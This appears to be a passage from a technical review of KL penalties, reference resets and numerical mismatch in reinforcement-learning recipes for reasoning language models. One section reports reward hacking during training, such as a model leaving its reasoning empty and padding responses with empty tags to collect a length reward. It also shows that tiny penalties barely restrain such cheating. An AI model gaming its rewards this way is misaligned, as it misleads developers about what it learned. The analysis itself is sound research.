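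NVIDIA describes the new reference as the current policy in one place and as the "current best checkpoint" in another. These choices can have opposite effects if scores have fallen before the reset. Copying the current policy resets the KL to zero, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy towards the old reference. Copying an earlier, better checkpoint leaves the KL above zero, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards that checkpoint.

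NVIDIA also lowered the upper clipping margin from 0.4 to 0.28, switched to the k2 estimator and cut the window from 16,000 tokens to 8,000. To compute the advantage, ProRL v2 still subtracts the mean reward of the question's group, but it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. This gives rare successes less weight relative to common ones. In a group of 16 under GRPO, a lone correct response gets 2.2 times the advantage of each correct response in a group with four. Under the new rule, it gets 1.25 times as much.

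ProRL v2 also adds a length term to the reward:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left[1+\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

where t is the length of the response and T is the token limit. A very short response gets close to η_max, one that fills half the window gets the midpoint, and one that fills the whole window gets η_min. NVIDIA switches this term on and off, for example 100 updates on and 500 off, so that the model doesn't get stuck writing short answers. The reward itself therefore keeps changing during the run, on a cycle separate from the resets.

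NVIDIA reports higher accuracy at 3,000 steps than at 2,000 despite the shorter window, and presents this as evidence that longer training keeps helping, even on problems the base model never solved. But the last thousand steps used a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy would have kept rising under the original recipe.

### The plateau at 3,000 steps

In August, NVIDIA wrote that the model was still improving. In October, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from largely the same team, described the 3,000-step checkpoint as saturated. The team continued training from that checkpoint in two runs, one that kept the ProRL recipe, with 16 responses per question, and one that raised the number to 512. Both runs used 64 H100 GPUs and a window of 16,384 tokens.

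| Continuation | Extra steps | Responses generated (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 responses | 225 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 responses | 535 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 responses | 107 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 responses | 134 | 14.1 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
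| 512 responses | 191 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The model stalled even though its developers had been periodically resetting the reference as part of the ProRL recipe, so a fixed reference was not the whole cause.

The 16-response run barely changed between the two checkpoints, so Liu and colleagues go too far in describing it as degrading. Its mathematics score fell by 0.06 points, and its code score kept rising. Only the puzzle score fell noticeably, by 0.65 points, mainly because of one category, algorithmic puzzles.

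The averages also combine gains on some benchmarks with losses on others. After 225 extra steps with 16 responses, the AIME 2024 score had risen by 5 points, but the scores on AMC (an easier competition), MATH and Minerva had fallen. The AMC score was still below its starting value after 191 steps with 512 responses.

The 512-response run achieved the best mathematics score, 63.03, but took 30% more hours than the longest 16-response run. The fairest comparison uses its checkpoint at 122.8 hours, which leads the 16-response run by 0.83 points. Two-thirds of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where the 512-response model scored 3.3 points higher, equivalent to always solving one more of the contest's 30 problems.

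#### The mass-balance argument

Liu and colleagues chose 512 responses on the basis of a calculation about one training step. Consider a single point at which the model picks a token. Some tokens are correct, with total probability Q₊, and the rest are wrong, with total probability Q₋. The model samples N tokens. A sampled correct token earns the reward R_c, which is zero or more, a sampled wrong token earns R_w, which is zero or less, and tokens that never came up get zero. With a learning rate of η, the step changes the total probability of the correct tokens by

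$$\Delta Q_+=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c-S)\,Q_-A+(S-R_w)\,Q_+B+S\,(Q_+U_--Q_-U_+)\Big]$$

A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct tokens, and B is the same sum for the sampled wrong tokens. U₊ and U₋ are the corresponding sums for the unsampled correct and wrong tokens. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' probabilities, each multiplied by that token's reward.

The first two terms can't be negative, because raising the probability of correct tokens that were sampled and lowering that of wrong ones always helps. The last term can do harm. Suppose correct token X has probability 10%, correct token Y has 60%, and the other 30% is spread over thousands of wrong tokens. The model samples X once and earns a reward of 1. S is then 0.1, and the probabilities change as follows per unit of learning rate.

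| | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| X, correct and sampled | 0.10 | +0.0117 |
| Y, correct and not sampled | 0.60 | −0.0198 |
| Wrong tokens, not sampled | 0.30 | +0.0081 |

The model was rewarded for a correct token, yet the total probability of correct tokens fell. When S is positive, the update lowers the score of each unsampled token in proportion to its probability. Y's score therefore drops a lot while each wrong token's score barely changes, and the wrong tokens gain part of the probability that Y loses.

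With more samples, likely tokens rarely go unsampled. On average, a token with probability p adds p²(1 − p)^N to the unsampled sums, where N is the number of samples. The most any one token can add falls from 0.0019 with 16 samples to 0.000002 with 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, larger samples raised the total probability of correct tokens faster, and with very large samples no correct token lost probability.

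The algebra is right, but it's doubtful that this effect explains the plateau. In the example, the chance that 16 samples all miss token Y is less than one in two million, so the harm is already almost zero at ProRL's setting. The effect can matter with 16 samples for correct tokens with probabilities around 10%. Even then, the calculation assumes that all N samples are choices at the same point, but long responses to the same question soon diverge. After a few hundred tokens, most of the 512 responses are at points that no other response has reached.

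The formula also describes a simplified objective that weights each sampled token by its probability, while the actual training uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The simulation uses the same simplified objective, so it tests the algebra but not whether the simplification is reasonable.

Generating 512 responses per question might help for a simpler reason. If the model solves a question 0.5% of the time, 16 responses have an 8% chance of including a correct one, and 512 have a 92% chance. The model can then learn from such hard questions nearly every time they come up, instead of almost never. Liu and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, with 62% of the generated responses usable for training at 512 per question, compared with 41% at 16. The GPUs also ran more efficiently, producing 72.4 responses per second instead of 36.5.

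#### A difference of 0.0033

Besides increasing the number of responses per question, Liu and colleagues cut the questions per step from 512 to 128 and raised the learning rate. Each step still had eight times as many responses as before, and they scaled the learning rate by the square root of that increase, which works out to about 2.8 times. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient whether the responses come from many questions or a few. A run with the same batch size and higher learning rate, but with 16 responses to each of 4,096 questions, would have shown whether concentrating the responses on fewer questions matters.

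After about 140 hours of training per model, Liu and colleagues also compared the two models on each of more than 10,000 problems. The 512-response model's success rate averaged 0.33 percentage points higher (paired t-test, t = 4.84, one-tailed p = 0.00000065).

The t-statistic implies a standard error of about 0.0007, so the difference between these two models is probably real. But the test accounts only for randomness in the problems. Training is random too, and an advantage this small could easily depend on the random seed. One run of each kind isn't enough to tell how often a second pair would reverse the result.

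The difference is also smaller than the leads in the table, which at similar hours are 0.8 points in mathematics, 0.7 in code and 1.4 in puzzles. The table's averages give a 30-problem contest the same weight as a benchmark with hundreds of problems, which may explain part of the gap.

### Thousands of steps without a penalty

NVIDIA kept the KL penalty because its starting model could already reason coherently. He et al. trained the same starting model for 4,380 steps without a KL penalty or resets. They used ordinary GRPO, changing only the upper clipping margin, which they raised to 0.28. They sampled 8 responses per question at a temperature of 1.0, with a 16,000-token window, and kept all settings fixed throughout.

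The average score on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.65 to 54.87, compared with 53.08 for ProRL v2. The average reward rose from about −0.6 to 0.4. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, that is an increase from about 20% to 70% correct. Responses shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 within the first 1,000 steps, without any length penalty. Late in the run, entropy varied between 1.0 and 1.6 without a trend.

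The run also went through the training set about 66 times, with about 17,000 questions in the set and 256 used at each step. Neither the entropy nor the test scores suggest that the model memorised answers or collapsed onto a few phrasings, although one might expect so much repetition without a penalty to cause this.

He and colleagues then applied the same settings to another model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. Its average score rose from 56.74 to 64.32 over 3,440 steps. This second success, without retuning, makes it less likely that the first was luck.

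A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model can therefore train for thousands of steps without a penalty, but the penalty may still have been useful in NVIDIA's run. The JustRL run used half of NVIDIA's learning rate, which also slows movement away from the starting model, and trained only on mathematics. NVIDIA trained on several kinds of task, and the problem in Run 1 was a fall in programming performance. A similar fall in the JustRL model wouldn't show up in nine mathematics benchmarks.

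The claim that JustRL needed half as much compute as ProRL v2 is rough too. The estimate by He and colleagues, 140 billion tokens against 280 billion, assumes that every response fills the window, but JustRL's responses mostly used less than a third of it. The ProRL figure also covers training in five areas, while the comparison counts results in only one.

He et al. list nine earlier recipes for small reasoning models. Only four of them reset the reference model, and three of those four are NVIDIA's.

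### Instability from numerical mismatch

A long run can also break down for reasons unrelated to drift. Training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. The learner then treats the responses as coming from a slightly different policy than the one that generated them.

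Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Ring-Zero* while training a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Their first stage, which included a KL penalty against a frozen reference, taught the model to reason. But responses became very long, and the mismatch between the two programs grew until training was at risk of collapse.

To shorten the responses and shrink the numerical gap, Tang and colleagues had the trained model answer each question several times, kept the shortest correct answer and removed the parts that the model judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these answers and continued reinforcement learning from there without a KL penalty. This is a kind of reset in the opposite direction, because it returns the policy to the starting model instead of moving the reference to the current policy. It may also discard drift that had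 nothing to do with solving problems, while the model relearns the useful behaviour from the examples.

*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to remove the mismatch by aligning the low-level routines of the two programs so that both compute the same probabilities. In an earlier test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results matched bit for bit, and generation slowed by 8.7%.

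REINFORCE Zero, a new method, applies this to asynchronous training, in which the model keeps generating responses while the learner updates the weights. This saves time, but each response comes from an older version of the policy, up to 64 versions old in tests with software tools. To correct for the delay, the learner multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the model sampled it. Unlike PPO and GRPO, REINFORCE Zero doesn't clip this ratio, but it still trained stably for 20,000 updates. Its steps ran 2.4 times as fast as those of synchronous training with the same aligned routines.

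The 20,000 figure counts gradient updates. JustRL makes four updates per step, so its 4,380 steps contain 17,520 updates, and the two runs are similar in length by that measure. A stable run can also still drift from the starting model, because the correction, like clipping, compares the current policy only with a recent one.

*Scaling Up RL*, which reports NVIDIA's first run, describes no correction for numerical mismatch, whereas the recipe in *BroRL* includes one. Mismatch could therefore have contributed to the instability that NVIDIA addressed with hard resets. A new reference model wouldn't remove the mismatch, but clearing the optimiser state might discard some of the bad gradients it had caused.

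### Measured drift

The table below compares these runs and the OLMo-2 run from Lambert's lecture. Several cells for REINFORCE Zero are empty because the table uses only its headline results.

| Run | Parameters | Length | KL penalty | Reference resets | Drift from starting model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5 billion | 2,000 to 2,450 steps | β = 0.0001 | Three reported, all hard | Not published | Mathematics up 14.7 or 15.7 points |
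| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | About 1,000 more | Yes | Every 200 to 500 steps, or at signs of trouble | Not published | Mathematics average of 61.69 |
| ProRL v2, continued | 1.5 billion | 535 more | As in ProRL v2 | Periodic | Not published | 61.69 to 62.02 |
| BroRL | 1.5 billion | 191 more | As in ProRL v2 | Periodic | Not published | 61.69 to 63.03 |
| JustRL, from DeepSeek's distilled model | 1.5 billion | 4,380 steps | None | None | Not among the training curves | 37.65 to 54.87 |
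| JustRL, from OpenMath-Nemotron | 1.5 billion | 3,440 steps | None | None | Not among the training curves | 56.74 to 64.32 |
| REINFORCE Zero | | 20,000 updates | | | | Stable |
| OLMo-2 run | 7 billion | About 1 million responses | None | None | Plotted: rises, then fluctuates | Reward climbs |

The mathematics scores of NVIDIA and JustRL come from different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

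The only run with a published drift curve is fairly short. JustRL's longer run generated about 9 million responses, nine times as many. It is unknown whether drift would keep levelling off in a run that long or start to rise again.

Some of the missing figures would be easy to obtain. The trained models from NVIDIA and JustRL are public, as are their starting models, so anyone could measure how far each model had drifted by the end of its run. Comparing the two would show whether a penalty of 0.0001 with resets, as NVIDIA used, keeps a model closer to its starting point than JustRL's training without a penalty. Measuring drift during the runs would require checkpoints saved along the way.

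## Published recipes that drop, keep or restore the KL penalty

NVIDIA and the JustRL team each trained the same distilled model for thousands of steps, but only NVIDIA used a KL penalty. Other developers have also disagreed about whether to use one since early 2025. Most explain their choice in a sentence or two, and some of their reasons contradict each other.

### The case for dropping it

Many later recipes borrow from *DAPO* (2025), a set of changes to GRPO for training language models to reason at length. Its objective has no KL term. According to *Scaling Up RL*, DAPO and three other works justify removing the term by saying that models naturally diverge when they learn chain-of-thought (written, step-by-step) reasoning. A KL penalty makes sense if a developer wants to change only a model's conversational style, but a pretrained model that has to start writing thousands of tokens of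 reasoning can't stay close to its original behaviour.

Mistral dropped the KL penalty when training its reasoning models because the penalty didn't keep them close to the starting model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in GRPO "the policy diverges substantially regardless".

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork, describes training distilled versions of R1 in stages, with a longer context window at each stage. With a KL coefficient β of 0.001, the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model in the second stage, and the AIME 2024 score stopped improving. The team set β to zero for all the models it released.

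Mistral found the penalty too weak to matter, while Skywork found it strong enough to undo training. Both can be right, because the penalty's effect depends on how strong the reward signal is. GRPO gets no reward signal from a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, but the penalty still applies to the model's responses to that question. If 60% of the questions in a batch are like that, the penalty weighs 2.5 times as much against the reward as it would if every question gave a signal. He and colleagues at Skywork describe this effect and remove such questions from their batches, as DAPO does. However, the formula for their penalised run sums the penalty over all sampled questions. Unless the notation is loose, the effect was still present in the test that persuaded them to drop the penalty.

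#### Cost

Mistral's other reason is that keeping a copy of the reference model has "a compute cost we find unjustified". The copy has to score every token of every response. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the learner's computation. The proportional increase for the whole run is smaller, because generating the responses also takes a lot of time.

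The frozen reference model also takes memory, but much less than training does. In a common setup, training with AdamW needs about 16 bytes per parameter, and the reference model needs 2. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 512 gigabytes for training and 64 for the reference model. DeepSeek's training system loads the reference model to score a batch and then moves it out of GPU memory, so the main remaining overhead is computation.

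Saving memory can't explain every decision to drop the KL penalty. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) also omits it, without explaining why, but trains a second large network to predict rewards, as PPO does. That network takes far more memory than a frozen copy of the starting model would.

#### Rewards that are harder to game

When a learned model supplies the reward, its scores are reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. A KL penalty keeps the policy's responses within that range. Without it, the policy may find odd responses that score well without being good (*reward hacking*). A program that compares an answer with the correct one doesn't have this limitation, so the penalty seems to lose part of its purpose.

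This argument is reasonable, but the recipes use it mainly to justify their choice of rewards. *DAPO* cites reward hacking as a reason to prefer rule-based rewards, not as a reason to drop the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version of the paper by Guo and colleagues, also chooses rule-based rewards for this reason, and it keeps the penalty. R1's final stage did use learned rewards, but DeepSeek limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

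Models can also exploit rewards computed by a program. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a model being trained on spatial questions about videos left the reasoning part of its responses empty. After a reward for length was added, some responses earned it by including more empty tags. Skywork tried not penalising responses that hit the token limit, and the share of such responses rose steadily.

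But a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 or 0.001 wouldn't have prevented much of this reward hacking, so dropping it gives up very little protection. Suppose the starting model would produce some cheat once in a million tries, and the cheat gets the full reward of 1. A policy that always used the cheat would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the starting model, and NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.0001 would reduce its reward by only 0.0014. The coefficient would have to be about 0.07 for the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty to cheat only half the time.

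### The case for keeping it

*Scaling Up RL* accepts the argument for removing the KL penalty, but only for pretrained models that have not been fine-tuned. NVIDIA found that a small penalty kept training stable and entropy up in its distilled model. It also expected the penalty to reduce overfitting to accidental features of the reward.

Other developers' choices don't consistently follow this pattern, although the idea is plausible because a model that already reasons well has more to lose by drifting from its starting point. DAPO and VAPO fit the pattern, since both started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and dropped the penalty. DeepSeek also started R1-Zero from a pretrained model but kept a penalty of 0.001 with regular resets, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Skywork and the JustRL team started from models distilled from R1, as NVIDIA did, and trained them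 successfully without a penalty. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues did the reverse of what NVIDIA recommends, using a penalty on the pretrained model and none after fine-tuning.

Skywork's problem closely resembles the one that led NVIDIA to reset its reference model. Both teams describe a penalty that increasingly hindered training. In Skywork's second stage, the reference was still the original distilled model, although the policy had been through a whole stage of training. NVIDIA would have replaced the reference at that point, but Skywork removed the penalty. Skywork's KL coefficient was also ten times NVIDIA's.

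*Logic-RL* (2025), a recipe for training on logic puzzles, also keeps a penalty against a fine-tuned starting model. It moves the penalty from the reward to the loss and replaces the k1 estimate with k3, on the grounds that k3 is more stable because it never goes negative. Shah and colleagues later got their best results with k1 in the reward, the arrangement that *Logic-RL* had dropped.

Some of the clearest evidence that removing the KL penalty can do harm comes from models that take images as well as text. *APO* (2025) reports that dropping the penalty made a model learn faster on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with pictures. The unpenalised model was ahead for most of the run, but then its score started to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting. Researchers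 could easily miss such forgetting if they evaluate a recipe only on the skill it trains.

The spatial-reasoning recipe originally followed others in dropping the KL penalty, but training collapsed easily. Restoring the penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to fix this. The recipe's developers suggest that the problem may be specific to spatial questions.

Such a small coefficient changes the best policy very little, so it is surprising that it makes any difference. If the recipe uses GRPO's usual estimator, k3, one possible explanation is that k3 pushes hard on tokens to which the policy now gives very little probability. That push can be a nuisance in a long run, but it could also keep a model from losing the ability to write ordinary sentences. Shah and colleagues also found that when the model generating responses was several updates behind the learner, runs were unstable without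 a penalty and stable with two of the four penalty arrangements they tried.

### Moving the reference

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI kept a penalty but regularly changed what it measured from.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 gradient updates, often enough for 25 replacements before the run ended at 10,400 updates. It used the same interval and KL coefficient (0.001) in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, which began from a model fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples. So, unlike NVIDIA, DeepSeek did not distinguish here between pretrained and fine-tuned starting models.

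The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Unlike NVIDIA's first recipe, DeepSeek's published settings don't include clearing the optimiser state. DeepSeek updated the reference on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for problems to appear, which avoids the timing problem with NVIDIA's resets. However, it published no matching run with a frozen reference.

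DeepSeek has a separate reason for putting the penalty in the loss. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the penalty adds up over the length of the response. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token and the coefficient is 0.001, the total penalty is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.3 for one of 30,000. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so this would discourage the long reasoning that R1-Zero was supposed to develop. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so it is the same for both responses.

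R1's reference model also changed between stages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. The second reinforcement-learning phase began from a checkpoint fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.

#### Kimi's built-in reference

Moonshot's method for Kimi K1.5 includes the reference in the learning target. Each round takes the current policy as the reference, then trains the new policy so that its ratio to the reference matches an ideal ratio. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 25% of the time and β is 0.5. Under the ideal ratios, correct responses become about 2.85 times as likely as under the reference and wrong ones about 0.38 times as likely, which raises the success rate to 71%. The method pushes each response's probability towards the corresponding multiple. If a response has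 already passed its target, the method pushes its probability back, even if the response is correct.

A developer can't remove the penalty from this method, because without the reference model there is no target. But the penalty restrains movement only within a round, since after the first round nothing in the objective refers to the original starting model. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy would still converge on the starting model's best responses if each round were solved exactly. In practice rounds are inexact, and their errors can accumulate because nothing pulls the policy back.

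### A different penalty for each subject

By December 2025, DeepSeek had stopped using a single KL penalty strength for all domains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that domains benefit from different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results.

The range of training tasks may explain the disagreement between recipes better than the starting model does. DAPO, VAPO and JustRL leave out the penalty and report results mainly on mathematics. NVIDIA and DeepSeek-V3.2, which use a penalty, train on a wider range of tasks. NVIDIA trained on five kinds of task and first saw signs of trouble in programming. DeepSeek-V3.2 combines reasoning, software tools and general conversation in one stage of reinforcement learning. A language model grades the general tasks, so the old worry that a model will exploit flaws in a learned reward applies to them again. Two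 recipes don't fit this pattern. Logic-RL trained on a narrow set of puzzles and kept its penalty, and Skywork trained on code as well as mathematics without one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also doesn't list the penalty coefficient for each domain.

DeepSeek also changed the estimator. It multiplies k3 by ρ, the probability ratio used in clipping, much as *EMA Policy Gradient* does:

$$\hat D=\rho\,(r-1-\ln r)$$

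where r is again the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The new factor changes the gradient. Differentiating with respect to the token's log-probability gives ρ(r − 1 − ln r) from the factor and ρ(1 − r) from k3 itself. The r terms cancel, leaving −ρ ln r. For a token whose probability has fallen from 0.1 to one in a million, R1's coefficient of 0.001 gives an upward push of about 100 with ordinary k3 and about 0.01 with the corrected version.

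According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the noisy updates from plain k3 accumulate, make the model's samples worse and destabilise training. DeepSeek gives no figures for how often this happened, but it had some experience with plain k3 from training R1. The KL penalty's bad reputation may therefore be partly due to the estimator. Mistral and Skywork made their decisions before DeepSeek's recipe included the correction, and Skywork's test used plain k3.

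### Limits on each update

A recipe without a KL penalty usually still limits how much the policy can change in one round. DAPO, for example, keeps clipping and sets the upper margin to 0.28, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes. VAPO uses a lower margin of 0.2 and an upper margin of 0.28. With both margins at 0.2, its AIME 2024 score fell from 60 to 46, so the choice of margin can matter a great deal even without a penalty. However, clipping does not limit how far the policy can drift over many rounds.

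In R1's first stage, DeepSeek kept the KL penalty and set the clipping margin to 10. A token in a correct response could become 11 times as likely before clipping had any effect. For wrong responses, the lower bound was 1 − 10 = −9. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping never applied to them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a lower margin cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one may cause instability.

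Skywork also made only one gradient update per sampling round for its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, so clipping had no effect. Its final recipe still had a safeguard, a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below 0.2 and increased until entropy recovered.

For its experiments on entropy, Skywork also trained a 7-billion-parameter baseline with no KL penalty, no effective clipping and no entropy control. The run lasted 2,700 steps, or about 2.8 million responses. It reached 69.2% on AIME 2024, close to the released model's 70.2%, and its entropy declined only gradually. A learning rate of 0.000001 and the use of fresh responses for every update still limited how far the model could move. When Skywork made two or four updates per round instead of one, entropy collapsed quickly and scores were worse. Fresh data may therefore matter more than a reference model for stability over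 a few thousand steps.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also has a limit that applies only to wrong responses. It averages log(old probability / current probability) over the response's tokens and ignores the response if the average exceeds a threshold. If the typical token has become 10% less likely since the model wrote it, the average is about 0.11. The idea is that a model learns most from mistakes it would still make, and that old mistakes can mislead it. The old probabilities come directly from the program that generated the response, so the test also detects numerical mismatch between that program and the learner.

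### Comparing the recipes

The table lists the penalty against a reference model only. All resets are to a more recent policy.

| Recipe | Date | Starting model | β | Estimator | Reset interval | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | January 2025 | Moonshot's own | Above 0 | None; fits the log ratio | Every round | The method requires a reference |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Pretrained for R1-Zero, fine-tuned for R1 | 0.001 | k3 | 400 updates | Balances exploration and stability |
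| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Pretrained, 32 billion parameters | 0 | | | Long reasoning diverges anyway |
| *VAPO* | April 2025 | Pretrained, 32 billion | 0 | | | None |
| Skywork-OR1 | May 2025 | Distilled from R1, 7 and 32 billion | 0 | | | Penalty pulled the policy back |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | Mistral's own | 0 | | | Policy diverges anyway; cost |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | Distilled from R1, 1.5 billion | 0.0001 | k3 | When scores fell or stalled | Stability and entropy |
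| ProRL v2 | August 2025 | NVIDIA's earlier checkpoint | Above 0 | k2 | 200 to 500 steps, or sooner | Continued improvement |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Fine-tuned on specialist models' outputs | Varies by domain, sometimes 0 | Corrected k3 | None described | Domains need different strengths |

The scores behind these rows don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. On the same pretrained model, DeepSeek's GRPO recipe reached 47 on AIME 2024, and DAPO reached 50 in half as many updates. DAPO dropped the penalty, but it also changed the clipping, the sampling of questions, the weighting of tokens and the treatment of overlong responses. In VAPO's tests, undoing the clipping change alone lowered the score by 14 points, and undoing the token weighting lowered it by 7. Both drops are larger than the 3-point gap between DAPO and GRPO. The tests removed seven of VAPO's components one at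 a time, but none of them restored a KL penalty.

The recipes also borrow from one another, so they are not independent evidence. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, adopts DAPO's removal of the penalty along with DAPO's sampling and token weighting. NVIDIA adopted DAPO's clipping and sampling but kept the penalty. A developer who adopts a package that works has little reason to do a second large run to check each part, and developers seldom publish technical reports on failed runs.

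The sample is also skewed towards companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models but publish little about how they train them, so it is unclear whether they penalise drift.

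## Controlled experiments on the penalty and the reset

Published recipes differ in many ways at once, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the penalty or the reset. A few experiments change only one of these. In them, a small penalty slows the loss of entropy, and resetting the reference helps some learning rules a great deal but makes almost no difference to GRPO. It is still unknown whether clearing the optimiser state helps a language model.

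### Entropy with and without a penalty

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* compared four versions of its training setup. The baseline was ordinary GRPO with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The other three each added one thing: a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, the higher upper clipping margin from DAPO, or an entropy bonus that switches on and off to keep entropy near a target.

In the baseline, entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low. The penalty, the higher clipping margin and the adaptive bonus all slowed the collapse "to varying degrees". NVIDIA found the adaptive bonus the most flexible, but its target needs careful tuning. The final recipe combined the penalty with the higher clipping margin.

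NVIDIA doesn't quantify these differences, report final scores for the four runs or mention repeating them. *Scaling Up RL* calls the penalty a stronger and more stable remedy than DAPO's changes, but the comparison doesn't clearly show which works better. NVIDIA also doesn't compare the combination with the clipping change alone, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds once the margin is wider. It may not add much, since the JustRL run used a wider upper margin and no penalty, and its entropy didn't collapse in more than 4,000 steps.

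Higher entropy doesn't guarantee better learning either. In a separate test, NVIDIA reduced the lower clipping margin from 0.2 to 0.1. Entropy rose, but the model learned less well.

The effect on entropy is surprising given how small the penalty is. Penalizing reverse KL rewards entropy, because reverse KL equals the policy's negative entropy plus a term that depends on the reference. But at β = 0.0001, an extra nat of entropy per token would add only 0.0001 to the objective, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The k3 estimator could explain the effect, because it occasionally produces large gradients that raise the probability of tokens that had fallen close to zero, which widens the distribution. Repeating the comparison with k2 would test this.

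NVIDIA's four gradient updates per sampling round may also contribute to the problem, because Skywork saw a quick collapse only when it made more than one update per round. The penalty might be compensating for reused data, in which case training on fresher responses could have the same effect.

### Resetting the reference and nothing else

Zhang and Zhang ran the most direct test of reference resets. They trained the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 73,000 mathematics problems, with 0/1 rewards and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Each run lasted 8,000 gradient updates, the same number as in 2,000 steps at NVIDIA's settings, but each update used a quarter as many responses.

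They compared three learning rules: GRPO, an earlier method called AGRO, and their own method, Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO). For each rule, they either kept the starting model as the reference throughout or reset the reference every 160 or 320 updates. An interval of 160 updates is 20 sampling rounds, close to DeepSeek's 25. Their procedure copies the policy's weights into the reference and doesn't include clearing the optimiser state.

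The scores below are average accuracies over 32 responses to each of 1,506 problems from five benchmarks. The starting model scores 19.24. An asterisk marks an average over three training seeds, and the other figures come from one seed.

| Method | β | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.01 | 42.64* | 42.40 | 42.48 |
| AGRO | 0.01 | 41.48 | 45.07* | 43.86 |
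| GGPO | 0.01 | 32.96 | 46.58* | 44.96 |
| GGPO | 0.1 | 30.98 | 45.50 | |

The uneven seed counts matter little. All the single-seed runs used the same seed, and Zhang and Zhang also report that seed's results for the three averaged settings. On that seed, GRPO scored 42.55 with a fixed reference, and resets changed its score by at most 0.15 points. AGRO gained 3.6 points from resets every 160 updates, and GGPO gained 13.6. The standard deviation between seeds was under 0.2 points in every setting run with three seeds. Fixed-reference GGPO could vary more than that, but hardly enough to produce a 13.6-point gap.

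With a fixed reference model, GGPO improved early and then levelled off. Its gain over the starting model was about half of its gain with resets. With resets every 160 updates, it was still improving at the end of the run. The shorter reset interval worked better for both AGRO and GGPO, and nobody tested an interval below 160 updates.

These results don't fit the idealised calculation in which resets compose. By that calculation, 50 resets at β = 0.01 are equivalent to a fixed reference with β = 0.0002, so a weaker penalty should work as well as resetting. Zhang and Zhang didn't run that exact comparison, but their other runs make the equivalence look unlikely. With a fixed reference, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised GGPO's score by only 2 points, whereas keeping β at 0.1 and adding resets raised it by 14.5.

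The fixed reference also did not rule out high scores in principle. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, which would raise a 1% success rate to 99.6%. The problem must therefore come from how the reference affects each update during training.

### Where the reference enters the update

The three rules use the reference differently. For each response, Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. A response that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference has a Δ of about 3.

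GRPO calculates advantages from rewards alone and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. AGRO subtracts βΔ from each response's reward before comparing the responses in a group. GGPO gives each response a share of the group's total weight,

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\,r_i/\beta-\Delta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j/\beta-\Delta_j}}$$

and then uses (Gq_i − 1)/√(G − 1) in place of the advantage, where G is the group size. β divides the reward but not Δ. Making β smaller therefore separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, but it doesn't weaken the effect of Δ among the right answers.

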